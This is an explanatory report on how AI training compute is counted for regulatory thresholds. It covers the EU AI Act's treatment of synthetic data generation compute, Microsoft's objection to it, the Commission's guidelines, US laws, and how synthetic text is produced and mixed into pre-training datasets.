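# Counting the compute behind synthetic training data, and assigning compute to parts of a dataset

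## What is being counted, and why is it disputed?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Some laws place extra duties on developers when a model's training compute passes a set threshold. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

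Developers now train models partly on synthetic data, meaning text that another AI model has written or rewritten. The EU's AI Act counts the operations used to produce that text as well as those used in the training run. In June 2025, Microsoft asked for the synthetic data operations to be removed from the count.

### Operations in training and in generation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. To process a token, a computer multiplies numbers that represent the text by the parameters and adds up the results. Each multiplication or addition is one floating-point operation, or FLOP.

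FLOP is an amount of work, and it is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which is the speed of a chip. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 processor, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The EU threshold equals roughly 53,000 such weeks.

Training has two steps that repeat over the whole dataset. In the forward pass, the model takes in text and predicts the next token. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. In the backward pass, the computer compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and works back through the layers to find out how each parameter should change. This involves two calculations, each about as large as the forward pass: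 one carries the error back to earlier layers, and the other works out the adjustment to each parameter. The backward pass therefore costs about 4 FLOP per parameter, and the two passes together cost 6. For a model with P parameters that trains on D tokens, the total is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission (2025) gives this formula in its guidelines for providers and applies it to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The result is about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. Another model on the Commission's list trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

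The formula is an approximation that leaves out operations whose number grows with the length of the text. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their parameters on each token, P has to be the number in use. The error is usually small. For Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives a simple estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed one of 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%.

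A model that is only writing text learns nothing from it, so there is no backward pass. Only the 2 FLOP per parameter remain:

C ≈ 2 × P × T

Here P is the size of the generator, the model that writes the data, and T is the number of tokens it processes, including those in its instructions or source text. Writing a token takes about a third as much compute as training on it if the generator and the new model are the same size, and about the same amount if the generator is three times as large, not counting the tokens the generator has to read.

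### Counting from the hardware

A developer can also start from the machines:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip, and U the share of that peak the chips reach. U is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues put the typical range for language models at 20% to 60%. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. With a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, that is about 10^23 FLOP.

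Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough to try both, and found that the estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The methods differ more in how well they can separate the compute used by different training techniques. The hardware method counts everything that runs on the chips, but cannot separate the operations by technique when several jobs share the same chips. The parameter method can, if the developer knows the model's size and the number of tokens. A developer who buys text from a closed model over the internet does not control the chips and may not know the generator's size either.

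### Why regulators count operations at all

Regulators want to know how capable, and so how dangerous, a model might be, but they can test that only once the model exists. A developer can work out a planned training run's compute, 6 × P × D, before the run starts. Compute also tracks capability to some degree. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls as its training compute rises.

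Heim and Koessler add some practical advantages. Cloud companies can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. Compute also tracks cost, which keeps most small developers out of scope. They estimate that 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, assuming a rather optimistic rental price of $1.80 per hour for an Nvidia H100 chip. But they acknowledge that compute correlates only loosely with prediction error, prediction error with capability, and capability with risk. They conclude that a threshold should serve as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination.

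Regulators and industry largely accept training compute as a temporary proxy for a model's capability. The EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) calls it an "imperfect proxy" for how general and capable a model is, but the one that currently gives developers the most legal certainty. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on AI safety, also accepts it until measures based more directly on capability mature.

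Synthetic data makes training compute harder to count because some of the compute is used outside the training run. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of text, accounted for 90–99% of training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act. Developers have since begun to rely heavily on other methods as well, including synthetic data generation and extra training in reasoning. These methods can use a lot of compute and make models more capable, but Epoch AI notes that regulatory frameworks often don't count them. The EU addresses this with a broader measure called cumulative training compute, which includes compute used for activities meant to improve a model before its release.

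A total that includes more operations is harder to measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that any compute threshold rests on at least three assumptions: that developers can reliably measure or report their compute, that the threshold separates riskier systems from less risky ones, and that it will stay useful as the field advances. The dispute over synthetic data is partly about measurement and partly about whether to count operations used for text that never reaches the new model.

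### The costs behind a synthetic token

Datology AI, a company that prepares training data, describes two main ways to make synthetic text for pre-training. A large model can write new material from its own knowledge, or a smaller one can rephrase existing web pages into forms such as question-and-answer pairs and instructional passages. The second method uses less compute and covers a wider range of subjects. Developers then filter the output and combine what is left with other sources, mostly in chosen proportions. The new model pre-trains on this weighted combination, called the final mixture.

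Erben and colleagues identify three uses of compute behind synthetic training data: training the generator, running it, and training the new model on the generator's output. Human-written text requires compute only for the last step.

An invented example shows how they work. A generator with 10 billion parameters was trained on 10 trillion tokens. It reads 1 trillion tokens of web pages and writes 1 trillion tokens of rephrased text. The developer keeps half of the output and trains a new model with 400 billion parameters on it for one epoch.

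| Cost | How to calculate it | In the example | Also applies to human-written text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the generator | 6 × generator's parameters × its training tokens | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | No |
| Running the generator | 2 × generator's parameters × tokens read and written | 4 × 10^22 FLOP | No |
| Training the new model on the text | 6 × new model's parameters × tokens used | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes |

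If the developer had kept all of the output, training on it would have taken twice as much compute. Generating it would have taken the same amount, because the generator has already written a passage by the time someone decides whether to use it.

The compute used to train the generator is also hard to assign to any one dataset, because a developer can use the same generator for many datasets and for many other purposes. Sometimes a dataset has many generators. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a collection of model answers for training other models. Its creators used 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute.

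The dispute with Microsoft concerns the cost of running the generator, or generation compute.

### Microsoft's objection

In spring 2025 the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, asked for views by 22 May on how providers should estimate compute. Its working document proposed counting activities that feed directly into training, and gave synthetic data generation as an example. Under the proposal, providers could use reasonable estimates where precise information was impractical to obtain.

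One response is public because organisations that lobby Germany's federal parliament and government disclose their written submissions in a lobby register. The paper, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, is unsigned, but the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), the full entry for Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, lists it as a three-page submission that the company sent to the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy on 23 June 2025. According to the entry, the company lobbies exclusively in its own interest.

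In the paper, Microsoft supports compute thresholds for now, although it calls compute an "imperfect" indicator and would prefer to judge models by tests of their capabilities, which it wants as an optional alternative. It considers compute a better indicator than the amount of training data because data quality matters more than volume, and it notes that providers will have to track training compute anyway, for example to work out energy use. It also asks the EU to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and observes that no standard method exists for measuring training compute.

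Microsoft is blunter about synthetic data, asking for an end to the requirement to track the compute used to generate it. Its two-sentence justification contains three claims and no figures.

One claim is that the compute used to generate synthetic data has no direct connection to the data in the final mixture for a large pre-training run. If so, a regulator could learn little about what the new model trained on from how long a generator ran.

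Microsoft also says that an entire synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in the final training corpus. Counting all the compute used to generate the dataset would then include compute used on text that the new model was not trained on.

The remaining claim is about whether anyone could make a narrower count. Microsoft calls it "technically infeasible to isolate compute used for portions of a dataset" that may be synthetic. This could mean that it is hard to divide the generator's operations among the passages it wrote, or that it is hard to tell how many of the new model's training operations were used on the synthetic part of its data. A developer would need different records to solve each problem.

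Microsoft had already objected to EU rules on synthetic data in April 2025, when it commented on the draft code of practice, a voluntary rulebook that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft asked the drafters to remove the duty to describe the methods and models used for synthetic data generation. It gave different reasons then, arguing that the draft's documentation duties went beyond the Act or risked exposing trade secrets, without clear regulatory value. The June paper's request on synthetic data relies only on the three claims and does not mention trade secrets.

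The European Commission did not grant the request. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still count the compute used to generate synthetic data, except where the data is publicly accessible. The guidelines came out on 18 July, less than four weeks after Microsoft wrote to the ministry.

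## What do the rules say must be counted?

The EU AI Act sets its compute threshold in an article and explains what to count in a recital, one of the numbered paragraphs before a law's articles that give the reasons for it. The main US laws give a number of operations and do not mention the compute used to generate synthetic data.

Under Article 51, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" is above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

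Recital 111 explains the word "cumulative", which Article 51 leaves unexplained. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, the total includes computation for activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The recital's examples are pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specific dataset) and synthetic data generation, which Article 51 does not mention.

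A recital helps courts interpret a law's articles but cannot create duties by itself. This recital explains "cumulative", which a binding article uses without defining, so a reading that left out synthetic data altogether would be hard to defend. This also limited what Microsoft could gain from a change to the guidelines, because the Commission can use guidelines to interpret the Act but not to delete part of it.

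Under the recital, an activity's compute counts if the developer intends the activity to make the model more capable and carries it out before deployment. Generating text to train a better model meets both conditions. But the recital leaves open practical questions, such as how to treat text that the developer throws away, text that another company's model wrote, and the compute used to train the generator. The Commission addressed these questions in its guidelines, and changed its position between the draft and the final version.

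### The April 2025 draft

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* described the recital as covering activities that are part of a model's training or feed directly into it. The draft excluded research, prototypes, small test runs and other work before the large pre-training run. It also excluded methods that improve a finished model while people are using it, such as scaffolding (software that gives a model tools or splits its task into steps).

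Developers usually have to generate synthetic pre-training text before the run that uses it, so a rule based only on timing could have excluded the compute spent producing it. That compute still counts because it is directly linked to training.

The AI Office acknowledged that this compute could be hard to calculate. A provider may have used another company's model to generate the data, or bought a finished dataset. Whoever generated the data may also have used rejection sampling, in which a generator writes several versions of a passage and a filter keeps the best. The draft noted that providers may not know the rejection rate. A company that buys a million passages may not know whether the supplier generated two million or twenty million, a tenfold difference in generation compute. The provision for reasonable estimates was meant to address this, and it required providers to document their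 method.

The draft also presumed that an approximation was valid if it changed the final result by less than 5%. This tolerance applied to simplifications in the calculation, such as ignoring some of the smaller operations in a model. The AI Office set no percentage for the reasonable estimates of generation compute.

### Two definitions in the final guidelines

The annex to the European Commission's final guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For most general-purpose models, it is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", which is essentially the forward and backward passes of the model's own training. For systemic-risk models, it is cumulative training compute, which providers also use to determine whether a model belongs in that class. Only the cumulative figure includes the compute used to generate synthetic data.

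The narrower definition matters because the guidelines also use compute to decide which models are general-purpose models. The April draft set that threshold at 10^22 FLOP for models that generate text or images. The Commission raised it to 10^23 in July, explaining that the example models below that level came from non-commercial research groups and did not represent the models the Act should cover. The final criterion applies to models that generate language, or that generate images or video from text. It is only indicative. For example, a model above 10^23 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model.

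Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train a small language model and 4 × 10^22 FLOP to generate private text for it. Under the annex, the relevant figure is 8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Adding the generation compute would raise it to 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, above the threshold.

A developer with a model near 10^23 FLOP has two official descriptions that conflict on this point. The European Commission's FAQ about the Act describes the 10^23 test as one of "cumulative compute", which would put this model over the threshold. The annex is probably the better guide, since it contains the explicit definition and the FAQ refers readers to it for what to include.

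The annex also applies to companies that modify someone else's model. Such a company becomes a provider with its own duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The annex's wording apparently requires the company to count the compute used to generate private synthetic data for the modification only if the original model is a systemic-risk model.

### What goes into the cumulative figure

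As a general rule, the European Commission asks providers to account for "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". This is broader than the April wording, which covered work that is part of training or feeds directly into it. The Commission considered a complete list impractical because training methods vary widely and change quickly, so it supplemented the rule with examples of what to include and leave out. Erben and colleagues had recommended a similar structure, but their default was to include compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, with specific exceptions.

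Providers must count the compute from the forward passes that generated any synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including data they later discarded. In the guidelines' example, a developer generates 100 samples and selects the best 10 for training. The compute for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all 100 to find the best 10.

The effect on the total depends on the keep rate, the share of generated text that ends up in training. Suppose that a generator with 10 billion parameters writes 1 trillion tokens and the developer keeps 10% of them. Ignoring the tokens in its instructions, the generator used

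2 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^22 FLOP

and the whole amount counts. If the rule covered only the 100 billion tokens that the developer kept, the figure would be 2 × 10^21.

Whether the compute behind synthetic data must be counted depends on whether the data is public, not on who generated it. A provider must therefore count the compute behind a private dataset it bought from a supplier, just as it would for one it made itself. The April draft had a special provision for estimating the compute behind such data, but this has been removed and the general error margin now applies.

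Developers often use a separate model to score generated passages and decide which to keep. The guidelines don't mention this filtering step. They exclude the compute used to train auxiliary models but don't explicitly exclude the compute used to run them, and the rule on synthetic data refers only to the forward passes that generate the data. Since filtering is meant to produce a more capable model, the general rule seems to cover it.

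### What providers can leave out

The European Commission gives a list of exclusions and warns that it may change as the technology evolves.

| Compute that providers need not include | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | It may be indistinguishable from other public data |
| Failed experiments in synthetic data generation, with discarded results | They improve the model only through what people learn from them |
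| Exploratory research that leads to more efficient training | Same reason |
| Model evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and other purely diagnostic work | It does not make the model more capable |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | None given |
| Training auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores answers | None given |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | None given |

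Discarded data counts if a developer rejected it while making a dataset, but not if it came from a failed experiment.

The exclusion for public data has no condition about who published it. On a literal reading, a provider that generates a dataset and releases it could leave out the compute used to generate it, although the annex does not define "publicly accessible" or address this case.

Distillation means training one model on the output of another, which the guidelines call the parent model. The European Commission confirms in its frequently asked questions that a model used to generate synthetic data is a parent model, and that providers need not count the compute used to train it. They must count the compute used to run it and to train the new model on its output.

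In the example from the previous section, the cumulative figure is 1.24 × 10^24 FLOP if the synthetic data is private and 1.2 × 10^24 if it is public. Including the 6 × 10^23 FLOP that trained the generator would raise the figure for private data to 1.84 × 10^24, so excluding that compute affects the total far more here than the rule on generation compute does.

If a new model starts from the parameters of an existing one, or merges the parameters of several, the provider has to include the compute used to train them. For example, training a model with 70 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and a developer who builds on its parameters adds that entire amount to the new model's total. A developer who instead uses the model to generate 1 trillion tokens of private training text adds about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 36 times less.

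### How accurate the figure has to be

The final guidelines replaced the 5% tolerance with a looser standard. Under the European Commission's annex, providers may use any estimation method as long as, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty. The Commission says it allows this margin because precise figures are hard to get, for example before training is complete.

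The 5% in the draft limited the effect of shortcuts in the calculation, while the 30% limits the gap between the estimate and the true total. A provider that reports 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP could have a true total anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, and the top of that range is above the systemic-risk threshold.

Because the margin applies to the total, a provider can misestimate generation compute by a wide margin and still comply. If generation accounts for 5% of the true total and the provider underestimates it by half, the total is off by only 2.5%. Staying within the margin becomes difficult only when generation makes up a large share of the total.

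The guidelines do not bind providers as the Act does, and the Commission acknowledges that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a provider that counts differently should expect to defend its method.

### Changes in 2026

The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a measure that changes details of an EU law without a full legislative procedure. Article 51 requires an amendment when developments such as more efficient algorithms or hardware make one necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission restates this duty in its questions and answers on the guidelines. It could change the rules on synthetic data in the annex more simply, by issuing new guidelines. Removing synthetic data generation from the Act itself would take new legislation.

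Early in 2026, a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission gave lower priority to several other items, including work on the criteria for systemic risk.

By April the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported for MLex that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, and that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. Erben and colleagues, who are advisers to the Commission, recommended using the threshold to pick out fewer models, only the 10 to 20 most advanced.

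The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation meant to simplify the Act's implementation. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes later deadlines for high-risk systems, a ban on apps that create sexual images of people without their consent, and several smaller changes. None of these changes concerns the compute threshold. The consolidated text of Article 51 as of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 and shows no amendment.

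Mayer Brown also gives dates in April and July 2026 for the guidelines on general-purpose models. These are probably mistakes rather than signs of a new version. The Commission's page dates the guidelines to 18 July 2025, and the content Mayer Brown describes, including the 10^23 criterion, matches that document.

### The Frontier Model Forum's principles

Before the Commission wrote its guidelines, AI companies had proposed a way to count training compute. *Measuring Training Compute*, published by the Frontier Model Forum in 2024, recommends principles for developers. Microsoft is a founding member of the Forum.

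Some of the Forum's principles resemble the EU rules. The Forum counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, and leaves out calculations that a computer repeats only to save memory. It also accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, the same figure the AI Office used in its draft.

The principles do not mention synthetic data. In the closest one, the Forum excludes the compute for discarded versions or branches of a model, which developers often train as experiments, because information from them "is not explicitly included in the final model". The same reasoning could apply to generated text that a developer throws away, since the new model never trains on it. But the principle is about models, and extending it to data is an interpretation. That interpretation would also give the opposite result from the Commission's example of the 100 samples.

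Under another principle, if a product combines several models that developers trained separately and never together, the Forum treats each as a separate model with its own compute. A generator and the model that learns from its text would usually be separate models, which suggests that the generator's training compute should not count toward the new model's total. The principle does not specify whether to count the compute used to run the generator.

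### United States laws

The US texts use a threshold ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and they are less specific about what to count.

| Text | Compute threshold | Generation compute |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and guidelines, systemic-risk models | 10^25 | Included unless the data is public |
| EU guidelines, general-purpose models | 10^23 | Excluded |
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | 10^26 | Unmentioned |
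| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Unmentioned |
| New York's RAISE Act, text of June 2025 | 10^26, plus a cost test | Unmentioned, with a separate rule for distillation |
| Frontier Model Forum principles | None | Unmentioned |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. These interim thresholds were to apply until the Secretary of Commerce set more detailed technical conditions. The order did not define which operations counted as training. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

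California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and also sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. It is more detailed than the executive order about what counts. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. These are all ways of training or changing a model, so a developer could reasonably conclude that running a separate generator does not count. But the law does not exclude it, and the word "include" leaves room for unlisted items.

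Reinforcement learning makes the boundary less clear. In this kind of training, a model writes many answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer uses the ratings to adjust the model's parameters. Writing the answers is part of training, so the compute for it seems to fall under SB 53. But the law does not mention the compute used when the developer has the same model write the same text for a pre-training dataset.

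The difference from the EU matters most for models just below 10^26 operations. Suppose a developer uses 9.5 × 10^25 operations to train a model and 10^25 to generate private text for it. The EU's method gives a total of 1.05 × 10^26. If SB 53 leaves out generation compute, California's total is 9.5 × 10^25 and the model stays below the state's threshold.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by applying "knowledge distillation" to such a model, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The bill's definition of distillation included using a larger model's output to train a smaller model with similar capabilities.

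Synthetic data could therefore bring a model under the law without adding to its compute total. Coverage depended on which model had written the data and whether the new model had similar capabilities. Under the EU guidelines, by contrast, a private dataset adds the same amount of compute per token whether it comes from a leading model or a weak one of the same size.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that would bring it closer to California's law. The June 2025 wording predates those amendments, so its rule on distillation may not be part of the current law.

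## How does generated text reach the final training mixture?

Developers can discard generated text at several points between the first prompt and the final training run. For private data, the EU guidelines count the compute used to generate rejected text but not the compute used in failed experiments. Microsoft claims that generation compute has no direct connection to the final mixture and that an entire synthetic dataset is unlikely to end up in it. Both claims also depend on what happens to the text between generation and final training.

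One of the most detailed public accounts is *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), which covers FinePhrase, a dataset from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets. The team first ran experiments in which various generators wrote over 1 trillion tokens. It then used the best method to write the 486 billion tokens of FinePhrase in a separate run, so the dataset is not a subset of the experimental output.

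### Choosing documents to rewrite

Most developers start from existing text, known as seed documents. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of the same name, with 6.3 trillion tokens, which the chipmaker NVIDIA built from 99 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The team extracted the text, kept the English pages and removed duplicates and near-duplicates. Two other well-known web datasets, whose makers had removed duplicates less thoroughly, still contained about 80% near-duplicates. Removing duplicates before generation saves compute, because a generator would otherwise rewrite the same page repeatedly.

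The team then scored the remaining pages. Two large models graded a sample of 460,000 documents for educational value, and the team trained small classifiers to predict those grades. These classifiers and a third, existing one were used to sort the whole collection into 20 groups. This step uses little compute per page, and it discards web pages, not text the developer has generated.

A high score does not guarantee that a page is useful for training, so Su and colleagues also tested the groups. They took an 8-billion-parameter model that was 70% through its training and trained it on 50 billion more tokens, about a third of them from the group under test. If each group had its own run, ranking the source documents took a trillion tokens of training.

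The team rewrote only the best and worst groups. It left out the middle ones for lack of time and resources.

### Writing the text

Mistral NeMo, a model with 12 billion parameters, generated the synthetic text in Nemotron-CC. It rewrote the low-quality pages once, in the style of Wikipedia, to remove noise and errors. It processed the high-quality pages with five prompts, producing a Wikipedia-style version, question-and-answer pairs, a condensed version, a passage of extracted knowledge and a list of facts. This yielded 1.87 trillion synthetic tokens, 1.54 trillion of them from the high-quality pages.

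Those high-quality pages contained only 451 billion tokens, but the generator processed them again for each prompt. Including the low-quality pages, it processed about 2.7 trillion tokens of source text to produce the 1.87 trillion generated tokens. Because the team had cut the documents into short segments, the generator also processed the instructions again for each segment.

For FinePhrase, the difference between reading and writing was larger. Its generator, the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, turned each of 339 million web documents into a maths problem, a list of frequently asked questions, a table and a tutorial. The documents contained roughly 350 billion tokens, and the model read them once for each format, so it read about 1.4 trillion tokens to write 486 billion. A dataset's published size leaves out the tokens read, although reading a token takes about as many operations as writing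 one.

The published size can also include tokens that no model generated. Su and colleagues appended the question-and-answer pairs to the original passage. They report 499.5 billion tokens for this format, and if that figure includes the original passages, most of it may be copied web text.

In other cases, a model outputs text that is still largely a person's work. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes using Microsoft's Phi-4 to clean up web pages containing computer code. Phi-4 removed menus and other clutter but kept the code, which produced a corpus of 428 billion tokens. Another model translated web pages from nine languages into English. Cleaning and translation require generation compute just as rephrasing does, so a developer who reports only text labelled "synthetic" could leave out much of the generation compute.

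According to Datology AI's *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), rewriting existing documents has become the dominant way to make synthetic pre-training text. The company says the developers of Moonshot's Kimi K2, Qwen 2.5, Grok and GPT-5 have reported using the method substantially or benefiting from it. Datology's own version, BeyondWeb, selects high-quality web documents and rewrites them in various formats and styles. One aim is to supply kinds of text that are scarce on the web. For example, only 2.7% of web data is conversational, although people use models mainly for chat.

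### Candidates and filters

A developer can also generate several versions of a text and keep the best, as NVIDIA did with programming problems for Nemotron 3 Nano. A model combined problems from coding competitions with ideas from mathematics, physics and chemistry, and wrote several candidates for each combination. Another model call scored the candidates for clarity and difficulty, and only the best one went to a reasoning model, which wrote the solution. NVIDIA therefore used compute to write and score the rejected candidates, but not to solve them. Since a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens per solution, choosing a candidate before solving it probably avoided most of the compute that the rejected candidates would otherwise have used.

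The filters for rewritten web pages are simpler. Su and colleagues removed incomplete answers, stock phrases such as "Here is a paraphrased version:", surplus question-and-answer pairs and anything shorter than 50 tokens. Ordinary software can apply these rules with almost no compute. The figure of 1.87 trillion tokens matches the size of the synthetic part of the finished dataset, so it appears to be the count after this cleaning.

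Hugging Face seems to have filtered hardly anything out of FinePhrase. Four versions of 339 million documents would make 1.36 billion samples, and the dataset has 1.35 billion.

The team had some reason to keep untidy text, since a filter for well-formed answers might have removed text that was useful for training. It compared 1,000 maths problems generated by SmolLM2 with 1,000 by Qwen3, a model of the same size. Qwen3 followed the requested format every time, while only 68% of SmolLM2's problems came with a complete solution. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still performed better, which Niklaus and colleagues attribute to its greater variety. Qwen3 began 115 of its texts with identical wording, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times.

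The team also tried scoring the rewritten text with two classifiers that developers use to select web pages. One classifier's scores had almost no correlation with how well models trained on the text performed, and the other's were only a moderate guide. The team therefore had to train a model on a synthetic dataset to find out whether it was any good.

### Testing datasets on small models

In a typical FinePhrase experiment, a generator rewrote about 10.5 billion tokens of web text. The team then trained a new 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens, half of them synthetic and half ordinary web text, and tested it on 12 benchmarks. When a prompt produced too little text, the team repeated samples to make up the difference.

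These experiments ruled out most of the options. DCLM, a leading web dataset, scored 13.8 on average. Of eight prompts from earlier projects, only one clearly beat it and two roughly matched it. Hugging Face also wrote nine prompts, and the four it chose for FinePhrase scored between 14.3 and 15.3. Larger generators did not help much. With the maths prompt, the score was 15.3 using text from a 1-billion-parameter generator and 14.8 using text from a 27-billion-parameter one.

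Hugging Face used more than 111,000 GPU-hours across 90 experiments to find its method. Most of this time must have gone into generating text. Training one of the small models takes about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly 100 hours on a single H100 at 40% of its peak speed, so training 90 of them would take less than a tenth of the total.

The final run, which generated all of FinePhrase, needed far less, about 14,700 H100 hours. The experiment that used the most GPU time ran the 27-billion-parameter generator with a long, complicated prompt. It took about 11,000 GPU hours (over 15 months), three-quarters as many as the final run. The resulting dataset was a small fraction of FinePhrase's size, and the team did not use it.

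Even the 14,700 hours may be too low. That figure matches the time needed to generate 486 billion tokens at 9,200 tokens per second per chip, the speed the team measured in advance. At that speed, 100 chips would have finished in six days, but the job took closer to two weeks because of restarts, failed machines and competition for the cluster. Some of the delay was waiting, but a machine that fails between checkpoints has to regenerate some of its text.

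### Setting weights, repeating and dropping

Once a dataset is ready, the developer decides how much of the training run to draw from it. Suppose a synthetic dataset has 100 billion tokens and the new model will train on 2 trillion. If the developer gives the dataset a weight of 10%, the model trains on 200 billion synthetic tokens, going through the dataset twice. With a weight of 2%, it trains on 40 billion, less than half of the dataset, even though generating the dataset took the same compute.

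Developers have a lot of freedom in choosing how much synthetic text to include. Niklaus and colleagues tested mixtures with 10% to 90% synthetic text. Every mixture beat the web-only baseline, and those with 60% to 80% synthetic text did best. Training on synthetic text alone usually worked less well than mixing it with web text. For tutorials, the score was 12.3 without web text and 14.3 with it, because the purely synthetic data left the models weaker at everyday reasoning and language understanding.

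Small datasets can be repeated many times in the final mixture. In its comparisons, Datology AI trained models on 60% web text and 40% synthetic text. One of the synthetic datasets, Cosmopedia, had only about 27 billion tokens, so the company repeated it when it ran out. For a model trained on 1 trillion tokens, that comes to about 15 passes through the dataset.

Developers can repeat some parts of a larger dataset and use less of others. NVIDIA trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC. That dataset has only 6.3 trillion tokens of web and synthetic text, so training must have repeated some of them. Su and colleagues used a weighted version of the dataset, so other parts may have appeared less often or not at all.

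The mixture weights can also change during training. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from Arcee AI whose data Datology AI prepared. The mix had three phases of 13, 4 and 3 trillion tokens, with more code, mathematics and science towards the end. Arcee trained the model on 17 of the 20 trillion tokens, taking the same proportion from each phase.

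### Using a dataset for several models

A developer can reuse a dataset without regenerating it. Datology AI used BeyondWeb and other methods to prepare 7 trillion tokens for Arcee's AFM-4.5B. It later added code and mathematics to this dataset to make a mix of 10 trillion tokens, which Arcee used to train two more models, Trinity Nano and Trinity Mini. The synthetic text in the original dataset therefore contributed to three models.

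NVIDIA built up its data in a similar way. For Nemotron 3 Nano, it returned to the second-highest quality group and applied the five Nemotron-CC prompts to it, producing 2.1 trillion new tokens. It added this text to a collection from its previous models. The compute used to generate the new model's data therefore comes from several projects, and some of it was used before NVIDIA had designed the model.

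Companies can also train on synthetic data that another company generated. Hugging Face and Datology AI both trained test models on synthetic text from NVIDIA's published Nemotron-CC dataset. A developer that reuses a dataset has to decide how much of the original generation compute, if any, to assign to each model.

### AI-written text from the web

Some synthetic text reaches the mixture without any of these steps, because people publish AI-written articles, product descriptions and answers online, and crawlers collect them along with everything else. NVIDIA added three Common Crawl snapshots from 2025 to the data for Nemotron 3 Nano, more than two years after chatbots came into wide use. Even if NVIDIA generated nothing from those snapshots, some of the text in them was almost certainly synthetic.

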